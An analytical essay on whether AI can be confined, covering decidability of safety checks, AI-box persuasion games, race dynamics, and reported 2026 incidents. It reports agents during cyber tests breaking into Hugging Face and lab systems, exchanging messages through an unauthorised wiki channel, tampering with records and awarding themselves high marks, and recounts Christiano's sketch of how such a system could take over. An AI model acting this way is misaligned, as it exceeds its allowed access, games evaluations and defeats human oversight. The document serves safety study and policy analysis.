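They published the paper in 2025 under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. But a question that is decidable in principle can still take far too long to answer in practice. Checking a network exhaustively on inputs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, would mean trying 2^1000 of them, or roughly 10^301. Franco and Gershenson show that with caps on an agent's running time, memory and values, its safety is decidable but "PSPACE-complete". That puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method for solving them can take exponentially longer as the problems grow.

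An agent's behavior is easier to check over a shorter period. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) deals with agents that are meant to accept correction. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever fail to accept it, but a verifier can efficiently check whether the agent will fail within a fixed number of steps. Pérez-Acle shows why checking takes longer as the number of steps grows. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that answers before the time limit is wrong about that program. A checker that has to be right about every program therefore can't do much better, in the worst case, than running the program for the whole period.

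The strongest part of Alfonseca and colleagues' answer is that a checker would lack the input it needs. It can simulate a program that sorts a list because it has the list, but it can't simulate a program's dealings with the world next year because nobody has next year's data. In ordinary software, engineers avoid this problem by proving that a property holds for every possible input, but here that brings back the problem of specifying harm to humans. This is a serious obstacle, but it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

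### Refusing whatever is in doubt

The impossibility theorem applies only if control must let every harmless program run. Without that requirement, it is easy to write a checker that refuses any program it cannot prove safe.

This example uses a simple language whose programs take no input and can count, compare, print, loop and use one harmful instruction, `harm`, but cannot run data as code. A timed test runs a program for up to 1,000 steps in a sandbox, where `harm` only raises an alarm, and admits the program only if it finishes without an alarm. A text test admits a program only if it does not contain the word `harm`. The last column shows a checker that admits a program if either test does.

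| Program | Harmful? | Timed test | Text test | Either test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print "hello" and stop | No | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Print the whole numbers in order, for ever | No | Refuse | Admit | Admit |
| If 2 + 2 = 5, `harm`; then stop | No | Admit | Refuse | Admit |
| Count to a million; then if 2 + 2 = 5, `harm` | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture; if there is one, `harm` | Only if the conjecture is false | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
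| Count to a million, then `harm` | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Both tests always finish and neither can ever accept a harmful program, but they also reject some safe ones. Each test alone rejects two of the four programs that are certainly safe, and the combined checker rejects one. Adding a third test that worked out simple sums in advance would allow that one to be accepted too. The Goldbach program would still be rejected, because its safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not settled.

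More tests would reduce the refusals but never eliminate them. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker of this kind refuses some safe program not much longer than the checker itself. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does harm if it finds one. A sound checker never accepts such a proof, so the program searches forever and does no harm. An AI that wanted to defeat the checker could write any number of these programs, but the checker would refuse them all.

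The small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues concede need not let any harmful program through, because all the errors can be refusals of safe ones. Melo and colleagues suggest a version that checks each output as it appears and replaces anything doubtful with a harmless default answer. This version doesn't have to predict what the program will do, but someone has to write the function that judges the outputs, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

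How much the refusals matter depends on which programs they exclude. As Pérez-Acle puts it, a gatekeeper needs a list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and the rest can fall either way. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the theoretical obstruction rarely arose. This is mildly encouraging, but the programs people want to run aren't random, and they might be much harder to prove safe. A checker that rejected every system capable of curing cancer would be sound but useless. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for proof-carrying code depends on useful programs being provably safe, which the theorem neither establishes nor rules out.

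### Wider claims of impossibility

Yampolskiy goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues and claims that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that". He says he aims for the first, but his survey of earlier work consists largely of quoted opinions, which can only support the second. He also considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.

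One of Yampolskiy's main arguments is about what control means. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under "explicit" control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. At the other extreme, an AI with "delegated" control drives the passenger to the gym for their health without being asked. People in control may give dangerous orders, and an AI in control takes it away from them, so Yampolskiy concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety. But a car that pulls over at the first safe place gives up only a little control and a little safety, and most passengers would be content with it. Yampolskiy replies that where human survival is at stake there is "no such thing as partial safety". A 1% chance of extinction is still far better than a 50% chance, even if neither is acceptable.

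He also quotes another writer's "theorem" that control cannot succeed worldwide, because somebody could take an AI with proven safeguards, strip them out and distribute copies that nobody can recall. This worry is reasonable, and if anything it is an argument for restraint, but no result about computation can establish what people would do with the software.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that five separate limits make complete control impossible. They differ a good deal in kind.

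| Claimed limit | What it rests on | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Gödel's theorem and paradoxical orders | Analogy |
| Indeterminacy | The gap between facts and values; the lack of an agreed moral code | Philosophical |
| Incorrigibility | Models of agents that may resist or neglect shutdown | Formal results about particular designs |
| Unverifiability | Löb's theorem | Formal result about systems that reason about their own proofs |
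| Incomputability | Alfonseca and colleagues' proof | Formal result about all programs |

The argument from incompleteness relies on the order "Disobey this order", which Haider takes from Yampolskiy. An AI that obeys this order disobeys it, and vice versa. The argument shares only self-reference with Gödel's proof. The order shows that no human or AI can obey every sentence phrased as an order, and an AI that ignored it would do no harm.

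Löb's theorem is more relevant. Haider imagines an AI that acts only when it can prove the results will be good, and that is considering building a more capable successor. If the successor follows the same rule, the first AI might try to reason that whatever the successor proves must be true. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from endorsing all its own proofs in this way. It doesn't prevent the first AI from proving particular facts about a particular successor, such as that it will never use a certain instruction.

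Claims about self-improvement need similar care. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. His conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety is too strong. A program could rewrite itself every night so that it adds 1 to any number it receives on Monday, 2 on Tuesday, and so on. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but it would never turn a positive number into a negative one. Developers could allow an AI to make only those changes that came with a proof of safety, but this would rule out many real improvements.

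*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the strongest claim, using Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. If this means unpredictable in every respect, the toy checker is a counterexample, because it guarantees one fact about every program it admits. If it means only that some questions about the AI can't be answered by any general method, the claim is true, but it gives developers little help in working out whether the questions they care about are among them.

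### Difficulty in practice

The impossibility argument establishes only that no company or regulator will ever have a procedure that correctly sorts all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe, however good its engineers are. Despite its title, Haider's paper ends by recommending imperfect containment and risk management. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are confident for all practical purposes that their phones will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and they say that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

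To convey the practical difficulty, they use the "busy beaver", the program that writes the most marks before stopping among all the very simple programs of a given size. No single procedure can find it for every size. When they wrote, people knew the answer only for programs with up to four internal states. The best known five-state program ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others had resisted every attempt to show that they ran forever. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that the 47,176,870-step program is the five-state busy beaver. The general problem remains undecidable. The six-state case is still open, and whether one of its programs stops depends on a number problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to solve since the 1930s. A modern AI model, with billions of adjustable numbers, is far larger than these six-state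 programs.

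## What has experience shown about confining AI?

Nobody has tried to confine a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from substitutes. The oldest is the AI-box experiment, a game Eliezer Yudkowsky ran in 2002.

### The AI-box games

In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI in March 2002 and promised his gatekeeper $10 if the AI was still in the box at the end. In July he played the AI again and offered a different gatekeeper $20. Both gatekeepers let him out, although they could have won by typing "no" for two hours.

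Those two games had hardly any rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, so Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set for later players. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and can't consult friends. The AI player also decides the result of any test in the imagined world, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one that works. But the gatekeeper may be unimpressed, argue illogically or drop out of character.

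Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, after people offered him thousands of dollars. He won one and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In all, he won three of his five games. The players agreed never to reveal what they had said, and Yudkowsky said only that he had used no clever trick.

The early gatekeepers had said that nothing an AI typed could persuade them, and any gatekeeper who released the AI even once disproved that claim about themselves. The games are much less useful for estimating how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the five games had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

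Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he did not want sceptics to read one and decide that they would have held out. But the secrecy also stops anybody from checking whether his arguments would work outside a game. For example, a gatekeeper might have agreed to lose $10 so that other people would take the danger seriously, and that argument would not persuade anyone to release a real AI. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A later player, Tuxedage, reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* having won once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and thought the AI's task far easier than most people assume.

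A real gatekeeper would have much more to lose than $20, but they would also have to hold out for years against something more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The games can't show which of these differences matters more.

### A controlled test of persuasion

Far better evidence on persuasion now exists, though it is not about confining AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

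| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth or so of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

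The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1. Across the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, and none was higher than the AI's average.

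The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited its replies to the debaters' speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words. When held to roughly 50 words and a minute and a half per reply, it did about as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

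This suggests some simple precautions for anyone guarding an AI. A slow channel with short messages would remove the advantage the study found and reduce the information that gets out, though the guard would still be talking to something as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A waiting period before any decision might also help, because the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers asked again five to ten months later. But waiting would help little if the AI could keep talking to the guard in the meantime.

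It is uncertain how far the result applies to a real gatekeeper. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to resist, and moving somebody 13 points on a policy question is very different from getting them to break a rule they are employed to enforce. The fourth experiment came closer to testing action, because it let people give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p. The donations were real, but the stakes were even lower than in Yudkowsky's games.

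### The incidents of 2026

The barriers that failed in 2026 were technical, and agents got past them without persuading anyone to release them. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and then into parts of OpenAI's research systems. According to The White Rabbit Report's *The Hugging Face Incident*, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

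It was not the first such incident. In September, Moody (2026) reported in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI agents had been using an old German-language wiki as a message board in May. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests. Other cases that year involved a Medicare portal, Meta and Google.

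Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes an AI looking for the answers to its test. In El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Paul Christiano says they were trying to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. The second motive is more worrying for containment, because an agent that understands its evaluators can more easily deceive them.

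### Bad tests or a bad sign?

The more reassuring reading is that people set these tests up badly and can set them up better. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists conditions that encourage agents to hack outsiders: the task is very hard or impossible to do honestly, only the final answer counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and harm to other people doesn't lower the score. Test designers control all of these conditions. *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026) similarly describes the Hugging Face case as the laboratory's failure to contain agents it was testing. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures the important issues.

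The systems involved were also far short of superintelligence, and their failures were survivable. OpenAI, which paused some of its training afterwards, could investigate what had gone wrong and strengthen its supervision and infrastructure. Aviation became safe in much the same way, as investigators learned from each crash.

Most of this is also true on the less reassuring reading. People did make mistakes, but people will also set up the confinement of any superintelligence. Some of the organisations that made these mistakes have more experience of testing advanced AI than almost anybody else, and one was a public body set up to make AI safer. OpenAI's problems also began before July. Its agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages in May, and Moody writes that the company seems to have known about the wiki for months before the public did. In Don't Worry About the Vase's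 *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with some good practical repairs but found little reflection on its decisions or safety culture in its report. Better software won't fix the whole problem if those were part of the cause.

Small risks of human error also add up over repeated set-ups, as the risk of escape does over repeated attempts. To keep the chance of a serious mistake in 100 set-ups below 1%, the chance in each set-up would have to be about one in 10,000.

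A barrier that fails against a weaker system will presumably fail against a stronger one that has the same reason to get past it, and a barrier that stops today's agents may not stop their successors. Developers can repair a barrier, so July's failure doesn't prove that the next version will fail. Much depends on whether developers remove mistakes faster than AI gets better at finding the ones that remain, which nobody has measured. The first reading seems right about what caused the incidents, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, because learning from failures works only while people can recover from them.

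### Christiano's warning

Christiano developed the more pessimistic reading in Toronto in November, in the first two of his three Hinton Lectures. In the first, on 9 November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

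In his account of the Hugging Face case, as El Diario de Sonora reports it, the agents discovered that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks. They then worked out that they would be penalised if the evaluators noticed, which set off the burst of hacking. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high marks. Christiano and Wiblin present this as almost the same sequence a takeover attempt would follow. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

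Christiano thinks the same motive could produce the first of these. A system that pursues a high score and expects people to interfere has a reason to prefer that they are distracted or that somebody has tampered with their tools. He described how such a system might take over a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. He asked what would happen if the same kind of failure occurred with the AI systems of 2028.

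In the second lecture, the next day, he gave his reasons for expecting those systems to be much more capable. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test of AI on freelance jobs that take about ten hours. The share that AI completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He had also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from one half to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data he used. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports him saying that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

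He compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip, but only if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, which he does not expect them to do. Infobae also cites his September estimates of a catastrophic loss of control, 4% within one year and 15% within three, which he called personal judgements. A 15% chance of such a catastrophe is high, though many people who heard "high risk" probably imagined a larger number.

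The best reply is that the missing steps make up most of a takeover. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) points out that no model tried to exterminate people. The agents wanted a good test result and got it by controlling the computers that marked the test. Fighting a government would have been far harder and gained them nothing more. To go from hiding a cheat to overpowering humanity, a system would need aims that outlast its task and some prospect of winning. Christiano's question also assumes that systems in 2028 will fail in the same way, although developers have two years to make that less likely. He described the damage so far as "very small-scale harms" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

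This reply is fairly strong against a forecast of takeover within three years, but weaker against the proposed mechanism. The agents had already tampered with records and attacked the system judging them, which is a limited way of treating human oversight as an obstacle. Developers are also trying to build agents that pursue a goal for weeks, so agents' aims may not stay short-lived. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Christiano's doubts about proposed safeguards extend to using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The same article mentions the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who sees no credible near-term scenario for human extinction but accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons. Christiano's definition of a takeover, however, doesn't require extinction.

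### The missing denominator

Neither side can say how often confinement fails, because companies publish some of their failures but not the number of comparable runs in which nothing happened. Three breaches in 1,000 runs would be alarming, while three in ten million might be reassuring if the consequences were small. The count of failures is also incomplete, since the wiki incident stayed out of public view for months and any unnoticed escapes are missing from it.

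The AI Security Institute's figures are unusual because they include the total number of runs. Misbehaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. But these runs tested hacking ability, and misbehaviour may be much more likely in such tests than in office work, so the rate can't be applied to AI agents in general.

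A long record without failures would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. After 300 independent runs with no escape, we could be 95% confident that the escape rate was below about 1%, but only for the same kind of system under the same conditions. A superintelligence would be a different kind of system, and if it were tested itself, it might behave well because it recognised the runs as tests.

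## Why would rivals race towards something both fear?

Suppose a company confined its systems so well that the chance of a catastrophic failure was only 1% a year. Over ten years, the chance would still add up to about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). If six companies were equally careful, the chance that at least one of them failed over those ten years would be about 45% (1 − 0.99^60). For the six together to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its yearly risk to about one in 600.

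This assumes that the failures are independent. If all six companies relied on the same method and it failed either everywhere or nowhere, the risk would stay at about 10%. Companies copy one another's safeguards, so the real risk is probably somewhere in between. They are also unlikely to be equally careful. With five companies at 0.1% a year and a sixth at 5%, the ten-year risk is about 43%, and making the other five perfectly safe would only lower it to 40%.

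*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a related problem called the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everybody. It can arise even if nobody is reckless. If six developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe design safe, there is a 47% chance that at least one will go ahead. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes probably couldn't afford to train a leading model today, but they may not need to train one to pose a risk.

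One reason is that a model can be stolen. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies them gets the model without whatever was containing it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in wartime secrecy, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. It adds that extreme security has drawbacks, since isolation and constant surveillance may put off the best researchers, and gathering a project in one place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

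Some developers also release their models' weights, which lets anyone with the hardware run and alter the models. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its combined index of test results, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. The lag is longer for some skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

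If the October figure holds, open-weight models could match the hacking skills behind July's break-in at Hugging Face in early 2027 at the soonest. The lag might grow if Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open-weight models, stopped doing so. If AI improved twice as quickly, a model four months behind would also be twice as far behind in capability. But a plan that depends on one careful company having no equals currently has only months to work.

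### Trading safety for speed

Developers could respond to these risks by slowing down together, but they might instead take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to explain why. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and there are n of them. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

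A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Greater fear of disaster lowers e, because it makes the difference between winning and losing smaller relative to the difference between winning and disaster.

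The maximum µ represents how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in ability that skimping on safety gains little. When it is close to zero, they are almost level, and in equilibrium they take no precautions at all. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.)

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s, and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, because the difference only matters if the AI works, so the team gains εse/µ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because it bears the extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at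 s = µ/(en). If that value is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take larger risks than stronger ones. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and the enmity between teams, e. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worthwhile only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety only to Δ/e before the runner-up has a reason to overtake it. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

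With µ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never makes the outcome worse in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Merging would also reduce the number of teams. More teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

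Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to take a desperate gamble. Once teams know something, more knowledge can help or hurt. In the table it hurts slightly, but with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, publishing everybody's capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The finding counts against proposals to make AI development more transparent but doesn't rule them out, because the information in the model is about how capable rivals are, not whether they are keeping a promise. The model's teams can choose how carefully to race, but they can't make promises or opt out.

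### A game between two states

Adding the option of not racing changes the problem. Suppose two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. For illustration, winning is worth 100 to a state, joint restraint 60, losing 0 and catastrophe −100. If either state races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that hits both equally. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win. These payoffs correspond to an enmity of 0.5 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, because the value of losing is halfway between that of winning and that of catastrophe.

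A state that races alone gets 100 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, so its average payoff is 100 − 200p. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| What the states do | Payoff to a state | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races and its rival holds | 100 − 200p | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| It holds and its rival races | −100p | −10 | −30 | −50 |
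| Both race | 50 − 150p | 35 | 5 | −25 |

If the rival races, racing is better at any p below 1, because the danger already exists and joining in at least gives a state a chance of winning. If the rival holds, racing is better only when 100 − 200p is more than 60, that is, when p is below 0.2.

Below that threshold, racing is the better choice for each state whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. At p = 0.1, each gets 35 by racing but would get 60 if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold is worth little because each state would gain by breaking it, even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

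Above p = 0.2 the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each state prefers to hold if the other holds and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

How sure does a state have to be? Call the probability that its rival will hold q. If the rival does hold, holding is better by 60 − (100 − 200p), or 200p − 40. If the rival races, holding is worse by (50 − 150p) + 100p, or 50 − 50p. Holding is the better bet when

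q(200p − 40) ≥ (1 − q)(50 − 50p),

which rearranges to

q ≥ (50 − 50p) / (10 + 150p).

Just above p = 0.2, a state has to be almost certain that its rival will hold. At p = 0.3 it has to be about 64% sure, and at p = 0.5 only about 29% sure. More danger therefore makes cooperation easier, provided that both sides recognise the danger.

These thresholds depend on how bad a catastrophe is and how much a state values restraint. If a catastrophe counts as −1,000, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of about 3.6% instead of 20%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives 5% as a typical median in expert forecasts of human extinction, which falls between the two. Two governments could agree that the risk was 5% and still be playing different games, because one thought extinction ten times as bad as the other did. A state that expected only 30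 from restraint, perhaps because it badly needed the economic growth, would race against a restrained rival at any risk below 35%.

### Riskier races and different beliefs

So far we have assumed that a second racer adds no danger, which favours racing. In practice, a joint race leaves both sides less time for precautions, and either project could fail. If the risk of ruin p is 30% for a lone racer but 40% in a joint race, the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold drops from 64% to 50%. If the joint risk is 50%, it drops to 20%. Above a joint risk of about 53%, a state does better to hold even if its rival is certain to race, because joining would add more risk of ruin than the chance of victory is worth.

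Independent risks would produce an increase of roughly this size. If two projects each had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 51%. With the payoffs above, if the risks were independent and p exceeded one third, each state would hold regardless of what its rival did.

At low values of p, however, a riskier joint race creates a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the risk is 10% when one state races and 50% when both do, each wants to race only if the other holds back. Each gains by convincing the other that it will not stop, but if both commit themselves too early, they end up in the joint race they most wanted to avoid.

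The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose State A puts p, the chance of ruin, at 0.5 and State B puts it at 0.1, and a joint race adds no danger. B then does better to race whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects B to race, and by A's own estimate racing too (−25) is better than holding (−50). A would have been glad to hold, but it races because B is optimistic.

Two states can end up racing just because each is unsure what the other believes. Suppose both put p at 0.3, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other puts it below 0.2 and will race regardless. Each can then be at most 60% sure that the other will hold, but needs to be 64% sure to hold itself. Both therefore race, though both would have held if they had known each other's estimates.

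Telling each other that they intend to hold might not work. At p = 0.3, a state that secretly intends to race gets 40 if its rival holds and 5 if its rival races, so it has as much reason as an honest state to sound frightened and peaceful. Reassurance is more convincing when faking it would require a large sacrifice, or when the other side can check it.

One state may also start ahead of the other, as Roussel and colleagues allow in their model. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which improves its chance of winning but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The choice depends largely on how much harm a catastrophe would do relative to the value of a safe win. Suppose the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By their formulas, two evenly matched states race if the harm would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe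 win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to do so, and above 8.9 times each pauses regardless.

If one state's lead is slightly larger than the boost it would get from racing, it becomes more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway. But racing is the other state's best hope of catching up, so that state now pauses only if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 3.6 times the value of winning. When the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times that value, the leader pauses and the other state races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A comfortable lead may therefore make one side more cautious without making the world much safer.

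The model is less informative about a lasting ban, because one state still wins even when both pause. "Pausing" therefore amounts to a slower race with full precautions. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs and additional players to future work, but they expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two assumptions behind a race, which they grant for the sake of argument, also make it self-defeating. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require a rapid jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvements. The AI would also have to neutralise nuclear deterrents. The other assumption is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

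If so, China would have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. It could try cyberattacks, or missile strikes on data centres and chip factories, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this, none of them attractive:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and America would have no rival to beat.
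- America might hide how close it was. But construction, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

If China can steal America's work on superintelligence, America's lead disappears, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the superintelligence it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control, but they argue that the danger is greater if the racers' own assumptions are right. A jump in capability large enough to be decisive would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that had worked on earlier systems might fail. Any system able to defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the state that built it.

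Winning the race would also be dangerous, because the few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. Even if the United States had raced to protect democracy from Chinese domination, those people could use the system to stage a coup at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. The threshold is low because they assume that winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as joint restraint, and people who favour racing would dispute that figure first.

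The argument works well against anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive yet expects China to stand by while America builds it. It is weaker against people who expect AI to gradually bring better weapons, better hackers and faster growth. Katzke and Futerman allow for this by treating a general technological lead as a separate aim that need not involve a race to superintelligence. But the same companies and data centres serve both aims, so a country could reach superintelligence without deciding to race for it.

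Two studies from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examine what happens before the race ends. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that states earn along the way, which give them a reason to continue even if the final prize never arrives. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up during the race, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

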